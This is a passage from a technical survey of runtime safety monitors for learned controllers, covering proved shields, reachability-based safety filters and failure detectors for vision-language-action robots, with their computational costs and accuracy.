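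The rule about the right edge, written as a statement about the next 10 readings, has three operators ("and", "always" and "not"). By Hebballi and colleagues' definition, it needs 12 time steps to settle, so the table has 36 cells. At one reading per second, the monitor updates up to 36 cells per second. At 10 readings per second, the same 10 seconds need 102 time steps and 306 cells, so the monitor updates up to 3,060 cells per second. Sampling 10 times as often therefore multiplies the maximum number of updates per second by 85, because there are more readings and each one can require more updates. Better programs avoid this by not updating cells that have already settled.

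The second method gives each operator its own small evaluator and arranges the evaluators in a tree, where each passes its result up to the next. They all work at once, so a new reading can enter at the bottom before the verdict on the last one is ready. Hebballi and colleagues designed a chip that works this way. It handles rules with up to 16 operators and time limits of up to 256 steps, takes up 0.55 square millimetres, and can process 1.25 billion readings per second. If the verdict on a 10-second rule depends on what happens in the tenth second, though, a faster chip still has to wait for that reading.

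He and Schumann call the extra computation for R2U2 minimal compared with the neural network, but give no timings. Their claim is plausible for 28 rules checked once per second. Most of the work probably goes into preparing the inputs, such as the brightness and blur of each image. R2U2's *Overview* describes C and Rust versions for systems with limited computing resources. Engineers can also estimate the worst-case time and memory in advance by adding up each operator's requirements, which is far harder for a neural forecaster on a shared GPU. R2U2 can calculate probabilities with Bayesian networks, but He and colleagues did not use this feature in their 2022 study, so its low computational load there applies to simpler rules than those in *SENTIL*.

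The rules save computation but often raise the alarm late. One rule in the 2022 study raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees persists for over 10 seconds. At 5 metres per second, the speed limit in another of the rules, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves sideways by 5 × sin 10° = 0.87 metres every second, so it would be 8.7 metres further from the centreline when the alarm came. That is within NASA's 40-foot (12.2-metre) limit if the aircraft started near the centreline, but well beyond the 5 metres that Sharifi and colleagues allow. Shortening the wait to 3 seconds would reduce the drift to 2.6 metres, but brief disturbances would then set off the alarm more often. Neither NASA study counts missed or false alarms, so it is unclear whether well-chosen rules would do better or worse than the transformer on the same runs.

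## Learned controllers checked against a proved safety rule

The thresholds that R2U2 checks on the taxiing aircraft came from simulated runs, so they are only as reliable as the simulator. If engineers can write equations for how a vehicle moves, they can derive a rule from those equations and prove that following it keeps the vehicle safe. A shield is a runtime safety monitor that checks each action the learned controller proposes against such a rule and replaces any forbidden action with a fallback. The delivery robot's monitor worked similarly but used a precomputed region instead of a formula.

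### A train approaching a stopping point

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. In each control period, which lasts at most T seconds, the learned controller either accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate B. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2B) metres, so a train at position x can still stop in time if

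x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

The shield has to keep this true after every action. It therefore allows acceleration only if the train could accelerate for a full control period and still stop:

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second, A and B are both 1 metre per second squared, and T is 1 second. Accelerating for one second takes the train 20.5 metres further and raises its speed to 21 metres per second, from which it needs 220.5 metres to stop. The shield therefore allows acceleration only if at least 241 metres remain. With 230 metres left, it brakes instead. Braking immediately would take 200 metres, so the second of acceleration adds 41 metres. If T were 0.1 seconds, the limit would be about 204 metres. A slower control loop makes the shield more restrictive, even if every check finishes on time.

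The proof shows that the first inequality, once true, stays true. Braking preserves it because the stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance the train travels. For example, slowing from 20 to 19 metres per second takes 19.5 metres and shortens the stopping distance by the same amount. Acceleration preserves the inequality because the shield checks the result in advance. Feng and colleagues write such proofs in differential dynamic logic, a notation that covers both control decisions and equations of motion, and check them with the program KeYmaera X.

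The proof does not depend on how the learned controller works, so the controller can be a network of any size, even one still in training. The guarantee also has no time limit, whereas the verified landing monitors covered only ten observations.

### Tightening the bounds during operation

The rule assumes that B is known. If engineers have to use the worst braking rate they can imagine, the train will crawl towards every station. Feng and colleagues therefore prove the rule for a whole family of trains. In one version, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield relies on a lower bound for θ and an upper bound for φ, which together guarantee a braking rate of

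(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

If θ is at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed rate is 0.6 metres per second squared, and stopping from 20 metres per second could take 333 metres. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.95 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.05, the guaranteed rate becomes 0.9 and the distance falls to 222 metres. The formula and its proof stay the same. The proof also shows that tighter bounds never turn a permitted state into a forbidden one.

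Another version deals with a track of unknown slope. Here f(x) is the slope's effect on acceleration at position x, and engineers assume that it changes by at most k per metre. A measurement ω_i taken at position x_i then limits the slope's effect at x as well, with an allowance for the distance between the two points and another for measurement noise. The shield combines several measurements with weights λ_i that add up to 1:

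upper bound on f(x) = Σ λ_i (ω_i + k|x − x_i|) + zσ√(Σ λ_i²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z depends on the shield's permitted chance of error. For one in 100 million, z is about 5.6. With σ = 0.1 metres per second squared, the noise allowance is 0.56 for a single measurement and 0.14 for the equally weighted average of 16. A slope of 1 in 100 changes the acceleration by only about 0.1, so a single measurement would be of little use. But averaging more measurements requires some from further away, which increases the distance allowance.

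### A budget for wrong bounds

Each new bound has a small probability ε of being wrong. The shield starts with a total budget, for example one in ten million per run, and subtracts ε at every update. The probability that any bound in the run is wrong is at most the sum of these amounts, so the shield stops tightening its bounds once the budget is used up. When noise follows a normal distribution, a smaller ε widens the noise allowance only slightly. Splitting a budget of one in ten million into ten equal parts raises z from 5.2 to 5.6, which widens the allowance by 8%.

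A second learned component, the inference policy, decides when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements. It makes these choices without access to the measured values, because it could otherwise select only measurements that suggest the brakes work well, which would make the calculated error probability meaningless. The shield also never uses the same measurement in two control cycles, because the vehicle's later states depend on earlier measurements, and choosing measurements based on state could reintroduce the same bias.

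### What the shields achieved

Feng and colleagues tested their method on simulated tasks. One train carried goods up and down a hill, and another had to handle a new track in each run. A robot with a lamp had to find a bridge across a river at night, and an aircraft had to avoid another whose intentions it did not know. The table averages three training runs per task. Higher rewards are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

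| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Irregular tracks, low noise | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Smoother tracks, high noise | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot at a river | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoidance | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes, and the adaptive shield also recovered most of the reward lost with the fixed one. At the river, the robot with the fixed shield never crossed, while the one with the adaptive shield learned to approach the water, switch on its lamp and walk along the bank until it saw the bridge. On the train tracks, small batches of measurements worked better when the slope was irregular and the noise low, and large batches worked better in the opposite case. In both cases, the learned inference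 policy did at least as well as the best hand-written one.

The absence of crashes is weak evidence that the failure probability is as low as one in ten million. The variable-track train completed at least 4,000 training episodes in each of three runs. By the 3/p rule from the ReSonAte case, 12,000 episodes without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below about one in 4,000. The one-in-ten-million claim depends on the proof, and the simulators were designed to satisfy the proof's assumptions.

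### The cost of each check

The work in each control cycle grows linearly with the size of the specification and with the number of measurements the shield combines. In the experiments, nearly all of it went into tightening the bounds:

| Task | Total shield time per step (ms) | Time spent on bounds (ms) | Share of training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 2.44 | 2.38 | 14.3% |
| Train on varied tracks | 0.38 | 0.32 | 2.5% |
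| Robot at a river | 0.53 | 0.48 | 3.8% |
| Aircraft avoidance | 1.02 | 0.79 | 7.2% |

For both trains, checking the action and choosing a fallback took only about 0.06 milliseconds. These times come from unoptimised Python on a server processor, so a compiled version should be faster. The overhead stayed below 15% of training time in every task. Each training step works out to 14 to 17 milliseconds, probably mostly spent on training the network. A deployed controller does not train, so the same shield would take up a larger share of a shorter step. The absolute time is therefore more useful for a finished vehicle, and 2.44 milliseconds is about 5% of a 50-millisecond control period.

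These are averages, and the shield's workload varies from cycle to cycle. A policy that stores measurements and combines them in one large batch does most of its work in a few cycles, so a scheduler would have to reserve enough time for the largest batch. Feng and colleagues also found that considering every combination of past measurements could become intractable, so the inference policy has to select a few.

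The four tasks produced 32 statements to prove at design time. KeYmaera X could prove 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. These proofs need far less computation than the taxiing forecasts, which took 7,500 GPU hours, but they require a specialist who can also write a correct model of the vehicle.

### ModelPlex: checking that the model still fits

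*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof applies to a real system only to the extent that the model describes it adequately. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method addresses this by deriving runtime checks from the model used in the proof. Some checks examine the controller's proposed actions, as the train's shield does. Others validate the model itself at run time by comparing the vehicle's actual movement with the movements the model allows.

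Suppose the train brakes at a nominal 1 metre per second squared. After one second, its speed should have fallen from 20 to 19 metres per second, and it should have travelled 19.5 metres. If the sensors report 19.6 metres per second, the brakes are delivering only 0.4 metres per second squared, and the proof no longer applies to this train. Comparing the predicted and measured values takes a few arithmetic operations and needs no examples of brake failure. It also catches problems the designers didn't anticipate, such as leaves on the rails, as long as they affect a quantity in the model.

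*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes how ModelPlex derives such checks automatically, with a proof that passing them preserves safety, and extends the method to systems whose state is only partly observable. The extension matters because a noisy speed reading will almost never equal the predicted speed exactly. The check must then test whether any true speed compatible with the reading would fit the model, so a less accurate sensor can hide a larger fault.

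An alarm from this kind of check may come too late. The train's fallback is to brake, and in this example the check detects weak brakes only after the train has started braking. If the train began braking at the last permitted moment, it will overshoot. An adaptive shield that had measured the weak braking earlier would have braked sooner, provided that the model allowed for such weakness.

### Why safe sets are expensive to compute

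A person can derive the train's rule by hand because the train has only two changing quantities, position and speed, and an obvious safest action. For most vehicles, a computer has to work out which states are safe. The standard method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which treats the problem as a game. The controller tries to avoid a collision while a disturbance, such as wind or a hostile aircraft, tries to cause one. Let g(x) be a number that is positive in states without a collision and zero or negative in a collision. The value of state x over the next τ seconds is

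V(τ, x) = the smallest g the vehicle meets within τ seconds, if both sides play as well as possible.

If V is positive, the controller can avoid a collision whatever the disturbance does; otherwise, the disturbance can force one. A shield can therefore let the learned controller act until V falls to zero or to a small margin above it.

The traditional way to compute V divides the state space into a grid and works backwards in time from the collision states. With 100 points per dimension, the train's two-dimensional state space needs 10,000 cells. Three dimensions need a million cells, or 4 megabytes at four bytes per cell. Six dimensions need a trillion cells and 4 terabytes, and the program has to update every cell at each time step. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes grid methods as practically intractable beyond about five dimensions.

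A better description of the problem can sometimes remove dimensions. Two aircraft flying at the same altitude are described by six quantities, two position coordinates and a heading for each. But whether they collide depends only on their relative position and the angle between their headings, which is three quantities. This reduces the grid from a trillion cells to a million. Refining only part of the grid also saves computation. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) starts with a coarse grid, calculates upper and lower bounds on the value in each cell, and refines only the cells it cannot yet classify. In high dimensions, the boundary between safe and unsafe states still has many cells, so this delays the growth in computation but does not prevent it.

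### Replacing the grid with a network

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a neural network to output V directly. The training needs no examples of correct values, because V must satisfy a known differential equation. The program picks random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The computation required depends on how complicated the safe set is, not directly on the number of dimensions.

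At run time, the check takes one forward pass through the network. A recent version has three layers of 512 neurons, which implies between half a million and a million multiply-adds and a few megabytes of weights. These figures hardly change between 3 and 13 dimensions, whereas a grid for 13 dimensions would have 10^26 cells. When the shield intervenes, it must also compute the direction in which V increases fastest, which takes a backward pass.

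Training remains difficult. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that DeepReach needs a lot of data when the dynamics and constraints are complex. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) avoid one source of instability by not using the slopes of the network's output in training. Instead, they try each control at its upper and lower limits and compare the values of the resulting states. Their method handled test problems with up to 80 dimensions. A shield trained with it ran in real time on a small physical racing car, using more than 16,000 sensor inputs.

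A finished grid computation has strong numerical guarantees that the network lacks. The network's output satisfies the equation only approximately, so it may classify an unsafe state as safe. *DeepReach* penalises errors in both directions equally, although only overestimates of safety cause collisions. V has kinks where the best manoeuvre changes abruptly, for instance from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. The kinks take up no volume, so random training points almost never land on them. According to *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), a network that fits the equation everywhere else tends to overestimate safety at the kinks.

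### Attempts to restore the guarantee

In November 2026, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, changed the training so that errors fall mostly on the cautious side. Their network computes

V = g(x) − τ × (a number that is always positive).

The estimate can therefore never exceed the present distance from a collision. Training penalises overestimates of safety until the network leaves a margin of ε, while another term keeps it from classifying every state as unsafe. The team proved that an exact solution of this modified problem never classifies an unsafe state as safe, and that it underestimates safety by at most ετ. The trained network only approximates that solution, so the guarantee does not extend to it.

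In the two-aircraft problem with six quantities, ConDR called 0.06% of unsafe states safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach. The team also used both networks as shields over controllers that simply flew or drove straight ahead:

| System | Dimensions | Collisions, no shield | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
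| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor drone | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Some of these runs may have started in states from which no controller could have escaped. In another test, the aircraft started only from states that a grid computation had shown to be safe. Against an opponent that used a learned attack, ConDR still had collisions in 0.4% of runs with the three-dimensional model and 7.8% with the six-dimensional one. Both models describe the same encounter and use networks of the same size, so the extra dimensions reduced accuracy here instead of increasing computation time. Collisions can be this frequent even with a misclassification rate of 0.06% because the shield waits until the aircraft reaches the boundary of the safe set, where the classification errors are concentrated. Errors in the slopes of the network's output can also make the shield choose the wrong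 escape manoeuvre.

Givens and colleagues also used 200,000 random points to estimate how badly each trained network violates the equation. This gives an upper limit on the error that holds, with 99.9% confidence, over 99% of the sampled space. They can then enlarge the unsafe set to allow for that error. This is not a proof of safety, because the remaining 1% could contain larger errors.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, obtained such a limit. They gave the network's formula to a solver that searched the whole domain for a point where the error exceeded a chosen limit. If the solver found one, they trained the network further near that point. If it showed that none existed, the limit was proved. Their example, an object with a position, a speed and a controlled acceleration, is essentially the train. The network had one hidden layer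 of 16 neurons.

Proving an error bound of 0.30 took 1,367 seconds. The solver found a violation of a 0.27 bound in 22 seconds, then proved that bound in 2,735 seconds after more training. Proving a bound of 0.243 took another 5,537 seconds, and the team could not train the network to get below about 0.22. The final bound is large relative to the function describing the starting region, which goes down only to −0.5 at its centre. The solver also limits the size of the network, so this approach is far from certifying a network with three layers of 512 neurons.

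Newer methods try to make such proofs easier. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on a procedure that alternates quick searches for violations with periodic attempts at a full proof, and makes the search more systematic across the state space. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs Equations* (2026) derives guaranteed bounds on the probability of reaching a set, but they hold only if someone verifies the error throughout the domain. If engineers use a grid for this, the computation again grows exponentially, although they do it only once, before deployment, and the vehicle still runs only a forward pass.

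### MOSAIC: asking a model checker during operation

*Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) leaves more of the calculation until run time. Its framework builds a small probabilistic model of a system and its learned controller from 20,000 simulated runs. It compresses the system's state to three numbers and divides the range of each into ten intervals, which gives up to 1,000 cells. It then splits cells that mix safe and unsafe states, counts how often the system moves from one cell to another, and uses the frequencies as probabilities.

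Every five seconds of simulated time, MOSAIC finds the current cell and uses a program called PRISM to check whether the probability of reaching a dangerous cell within ten steps exceeds 80%. If it does, a traditional controller takes over. On average across nine combinations of system and controller, the check took 0.1032 seconds and the simulation took 35.75 seconds. Xie and colleagues conclude that the overhead is negligible.

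The 0.3% ratio is a poor guide to whether the monitor could meet a control period, because it depends mainly on how slow the simulator is. Query times were all between 0.097 and 0.116 seconds, but one engine simulation took 156 seconds and one chemical-reactor simulation took 3.3 seconds, so the reported overhead ranged from 0.06% to 3%. The ratio also appears to divide the time for a single query by the time for a whole simulation. A 50-second cruise-control run contains about ten queries, which would take about 1 second in total. The fastest cruise-control simulation took 7.7 seconds, so its overhead would be 13% instead of the reported 1.3%.

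A 103-millisecond query is about twice as long as the delivery robot's 50-millisecond control period, so MOSAIC could not check every command on that robot. One query every five seconds would use only 2% of the available time, but the vehicle could enter danger between queries. If each step lasted 0.1 seconds, a ten-step forecast would cover only one of those five seconds. The times are averages from a laptop, with no figures for the slowest queries.

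Much of this computation could move to design time. The model does not change during operation, so the answer depends only on the current cell. For the cruise-control model with 1,507 states, checking every state with PRISM in advance would take about two and a half minutes at the measured speed. The vehicle could then store one yes-or-no answer per state, and each lookup would take far less than a millisecond.

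The safety labels in MOSAIC's model matched the simulated system 86% of the time for cruise control and more than 99.9% for the other two systems. The model's probabilities are plain frequencies with no allowance for rare events. Faster queries would not make it more accurate. MOSAIC's effect on safety also depended on its fallback, a traditional controller. With one cruise-control network, MOSAIC raised the share of time steps that met the safety requirement from 51% to 98%, while the share that met the performance target fell from 91% to 64%. In one of the engine tests, it reduced the safe share from 84% to 76%, because the fallback was safe only 72% of the time. The proof for the train rules out this kind of failure because it must show that braking is safe before the shield can use it as a fallback.

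## Robots run by vision-language-action models: monitors that are large models themselves

Proving a safety rule requires a mathematical definition of danger, which many robot tasks lack. A kitchen robot told to put a mushroom on a plate, for example, can fail by grasping at the bare table, picking up the wrong vegetable or stopping halfway, and no equation of motion distinguishes these failures from success.

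Robots that take such instructions increasingly run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a single neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual encoder that converts the images into lists of numbers, a large language model that combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder that turns the result into motor commands. The language model learns first from web text and images, then from recordings of robots doing tasks correctly. In many VLAs, each call to the network produces a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of it before calling the network again.

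A robot in an unfamiliar situation may change its plan from one moment to the next, which a simple comparison of the plans can detect. But *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a robot can also stall or drift away while its network produces constant outputs, which look consistent. Its monitor, Sentinel, therefore also gives video of the robot to a vision-language model, a large network that answers written questions about images, to check whether the task is progressing. A misread instruction is just as hard to detect from the commands, because a robot can move smoothly while picking up the wrong cup. Detecting that error requires comparing the scene with the instruction.

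### Why a written verdict takes so long

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It runs one forward pass per token, and each pass needs the previous token as input, so the passes have to run one after another. Each pass also uses practically all the model's weights. These are far too big for the small, fast memory inside the processor, which has to read them from main memory again for every token. Writing N tokens therefore takes at least

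N × size of the weights / memory bandwidth.

A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. A chip that reads 200 gigabytes per second takes 14/200 seconds, or 70 milliseconds, to read the whole model, which it must do for each token, so a 20-token verdict takes 1.4 seconds. Each token also needs about 14 billion operations. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) assumes that a Jetson AGX Orin, a common robot computer, performs about 17 trillion per second in practice, so the arithmetic takes only 0.8 of the 70 milliseconds. The chip spends the rest waiting for data from memory.

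The table applies the formula to four chips. The Orin's bandwidth comes from that report, and the other bandwidths come from *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026).

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Time per token (ms) | 20-token verdict (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 203 | 69 | 1.4 |
| Jetson Thor, its successor | 270 | 52 | 1.0 |
| RTX 4090, a gaming GPU | 1,000 | 14 | 0.28 |
| B100, a data-centre GPU | 8,000 | 1.8 | 0.035 |

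These are lower limits. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) measured 9.6 milliseconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, another data-centre GPU, although reading the weights should take only 3.7 milliseconds. Compiling the program into fewer, larger operations reduced the time to 5.7 milliseconds. On the Thor, generation already ran close to the memory limit, so better software would help less. A faster processor would not help much either. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) found that the Thor has five times the Orin's computing power but ran VLAs only 1.4 times as fast, which is close to the ratio of their memory bandwidths.

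Before it writes anything, the model must process the question and the images. It can process all these tokens together, using each weight many times for each read from memory, so on most GPUs this stage is limited by arithmetic rather than memory access. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 14 trillion operations, which take 0.8 seconds on the Orin, so even a one-word verdict would take most of a second. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) reports that once engineers have optimised a VLA, no single resource limits all of it, and preparing the images on the CPU can become the bottleneck.

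Designers can shrink the weights to half a byte per parameter. The weights would then take up 3.5 gigabytes, and generating the 20 tokens would take about 0.35 seconds on the Orin, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. Designers can also have the model detect failures without generating text. The monitor in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) attaches a small yes-or-no classifier to the first four layers of the language model, and generates text only to explain the failure. It can also feed the explanation back in to improve the classification, but then the robot has to wait for the text.

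### Monitoring once per second or in a tenth of a second

An April 2026 survey by Li and colleagues describes a conflict between safety and latency, because a check that takes too long can cause the collision it was meant to prevent. They find that designers respond by building two loops. A fast loop runs about 100 times per second and corrects commands that would cause a collision, but it has no information about the task. A slow loop uses large models to interpret the scene, but it runs only about once per second, so an arm moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre between checks. In systems such as REFLECT and FailSafe, a vision-language model inspects what the robot has just done, looks for the cause of a failure, and stops the robot or sends new instructions.

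The survey's example of a lighter monitor is RC-NF, which signals in under 100 milliseconds. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, train it only on successful demonstrations, 50 per task in their simulated tests. A separate network outlines the relevant objects in each video frame, and RC-NF samples points inside the outlines to follow how the objects move. It combines these paths x with the positions of the arm and gripper and a code for the task. The model is a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible steps (here 12) that maps ordinary examples to a bell-shaped cloud around a centre μ, with a different centre for each task. If x lands at z, the score is

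score = ½‖z − μ‖² − log |det J| + constant,

where J describes how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around x. A high score means that successful runs rarely contained such a combination of arm and object movements.

The team tested RC-NF on ten simulated tasks with three kinds of fault: a gripper that stays open, an object that slips, and an arm that heads for the wrong compartment. It had an average AUROC of 93%. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5, each sampled once per second, reached 82% to 85%. GPT-5 came close to RC-NF on the open gripper (91% against 93%) but was no better than guessing on the wrong compartment (49% against 97%). Much of RC-NF's advantage comes from its inputs. Without the arm's position, its AUROC for the open gripper fell to 63%, because the object hasn't moved and the fault shows only in the mismatch between the arm and the object.

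These results probably make RC-NF look slightly better than it is. The language models all date from 2025 and had no training on these tasks. The team also used computer graphics to obtain the object points in the simulator, so the test may leave out errors that a real camera would introduce. On a real Franka arm with an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, RC-NF raised alarms within 100 milliseconds when a drawer closed unexpectedly or a ball moved, and the robot recovered. The paper gives no detection rate for these demonstrations. The real robot also needed Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the objects in the first frame, so the system still uses a large model, though not for every check.

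### Calling the large model only when needed

If a fast check runs every time and calls a slow model on a fraction q of occasions, the average computing time per check is

average = fast time + q × slow time.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for a drone. An object detector describes the camera image in words, and a small language model converts the description into a list of numbers in a single pass. The monitor compares this list with stored ones from ordinary flights. The two networks take 53 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin. If no stored list is similar enough, the monitor sends the description to GPT-3.5 in the cloud, which reasons in writing about whether the anomaly is dangerous. This step takes 3.1 seconds on average.

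If 1% of checks trigger a call, the average check takes 53 + 0.01 × 3,100 = 84 milliseconds. But a check that triggers a call takes about 3.15 seconds, and that is when the drone may be in danger. The time budget must therefore allow for the full 3.15 seconds.

The average also understates the delay from false alarms. In their text-based tests, the team set the fast check so that about 5% of ordinary observations would trigger it. At ten checks per second, with independent errors, a false alarm would come on average every 2 seconds of normal flight. Each would start a 3.1-second wait, so the drone would spend about 60% of its time waiting for answers. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so the share would probably be lower.

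Sinha and colleagues plan the drone's path to allow for the wait for the language model's answer. The drone always keeps several escape routes that are identical for the first K seconds. After an alarm it follows this shared stretch, usually slowing down, so every route is still available when the answer arrives. The team proved that the drone then reaches whichever safe area the language model chose, if the answer takes no longer than K seconds. The drone succeeded in all 500 simulated scenarios, compared with 23% for a planner that kept escape routes but ignored the delay and 15% for one that started planning an escape only after detecting danger.

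The team assumed K = 1.5 seconds in simulation. In their measurements, GPT-3.5 took twice that on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, when both models wrote out their reasoning. A longer K forces the drone to fly more cautiously, and the time a query takes over a mobile network has no firm upper limit. A real drone would also need a default action for when no answer comes, which the team leaves to future work.

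In *Leap-VLA* (2026), the robot's control loop never waits for the large model. It uses the model's latest result, together with a measurement of how old that result is. This keeps the movements smooth, but the result of a check on whether the instruction fits the scene can be out of date.

If the slow model runs only after an alarm, it also can't catch dangers that the fast check misses. If the fast check detects 90% of dangers and the slow model confirms 90% of those, the pair catches 81%. Sentinel instead runs its plan comparison and its vision-language model in parallel, which gives up the saving in computation. It detected more than 97% of failures in simulated and real tests, on robots with an older kind of controller than a VLA.

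*Spotter* (2026) shows how much time selective calls can save over a whole task. With one robot model, successful runs took 34 seconds without supervision, 146 seconds when a vision-language model led the work and kept stopping to check, and 47 to 62 seconds with Spotter, which calls the large model only for suspicious stretches and to check repairs. The paper also found that the robot model corrected fewer than one failure in ten on its own after a perfect detector had caught the error, so an alarm is of little use to these robots without a separate way to recover.

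### Reusing the robot model's own computation

Like the activation-based monitors for single images, a monitor for a VLA can reuse values that the main network has already computed. In October 2026, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, showed how little this can take. They recorded the activations of π0.5, a widely used VLA, during successful runs, and labelled each moment with the fraction of the run that remained. Then they fitted a linear formula that estimates this fraction from about 2,000 activations. The alarm score is

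score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where t is the time since the start and μ is the average length of a successful run. Suppose that runs usually take 20 seconds. After 10 seconds half the task should remain, and if the formula gives 0.8, the robot is behind schedule by 0.3.

The calculation takes 0.026 milliseconds. Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates progress from ten video frames, takes 550 milliseconds on the same workstation GPU, even though it outputs only a number, not text. The probe also needs no examples of failure. However, because it compares the robot's progress with a schedule, it can raise an alarm when a robot is working slowly but well, and it may miss a spill that doesn't put the robot behind.

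Other detectors learn from failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small recurrent network using only one label per run, success or failure. Most of a failed run is usually normal, so labelling every moment of it as a failure would teach the detector to flag correct movements. Instead, training pushes the detector's highest score in each failed run above its highest score in each successful one. The network learns from this which moments are suspicious, and each check takes about 1 millisecond. On a real xArm 6, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) of 97% on trained tasks and 91% to 97% on new ones. An earlier detector that had reached 99% on one set of trained tasks fell to 80% on new ones. The drawback is that collecting the data requires letting a robot fail many times.

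*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a detector trained on each failed run only up to the failure, so that it learns warning signs instead of consequences. Gemini, a large model, is used only at design time, to mark the moment of failure in each training video for about one cent. In operation, the detector adds 0.12 milliseconds to a 54-millisecond call to the robot model, which the robot makes only once every 400 milliseconds. A detector that draws several plans from the robot model and compares them took 21.3 milliseconds.

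If a robot replans before finishing its last plan, a monitor can make a comparison that takes less computation, because the unused end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures the average distance between these overlapping parts and divides it by how far the arm is moving, since a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work. It combines this with a Mahalanobis distance on the robot model's last-layer features. On an RTX 5090, the two checks lengthen a call to π0.5 from 77 to 78 milliseconds and a call to another VLA from 136 to 139. Preparing the feature statistics beforehand took about an hour per task.

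The plan comparison takes very little computation but reacts slowly. A robot sometimes changes its plan even when it is succeeding, so the monitor smooths the score by giving each new value a weight of 10% and the previous smoothed value 90%. After a sudden and lasting change in the score, the smoothed score takes ten plans to cover 65% of the difference. This is 4 seconds in a robot that replans every 0.4 seconds, thousands of times as long as the computation takes. The feature check needs no smoothing and usually reacts earlier, but it makes more errors.

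Across six real tasks, neither check was reliable alone. The plan comparison worked well when the robot became jerky, and the feature check worked well when it repeated the same failed attempt. On a task with blocks, combining the two did worse than the plan comparison alone. Seligmann and colleagues also say that both checks can miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instruction. They suggest adding a vision-language model to catch these failures, which are the ones that first led designers to use large monitors.

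### Small monitors against large ones

Several studies tested a small monitor and a large model on the same data. The measures differ between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Test | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, ten tasks | Balanced accuracy | Hide-and-Seek, 84% | Qwen3-VL-8B, 71% |
| Simulated arm, six tasks | AUROC, whole runs | Progress probe, 91% | Robometer, 92% |
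| Real arm, six tasks | AUROC, single moments | Progress probe, 78% | Robometer, 75% |
| Real arm, pouring coffee beans | AUROC, single moments | Progress probe, 26% | Robometer, 53% |
| Simulated driving, noticing odd objects | Balanced accuracy | MPNet, 82% | GPT-4, 78% |
| Simulated air taxi, judging whether an oddity is dangerous | Accuracy | Llama 2 (7B), 52% | GPT-4, 90% |

In the first row, Hide-and-Seek took 1 millisecond per check and the vision-language model took 2.3 seconds. The test put the large model at a disadvantage because it had no training on robot failures and Park and colleagues counted a run as failed if the model flagged even one frame. Robometer's figures were measured after extra training on successful and failed runs. Without that training, it reached only 78% in the second row and 70% in the third. *ReAP* (2026) likewise found that a lightweight detector using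 only camera observations beat Robometer on two robot models. Size alone evidently does not make a model good at spotting small physical differences between success and failure.

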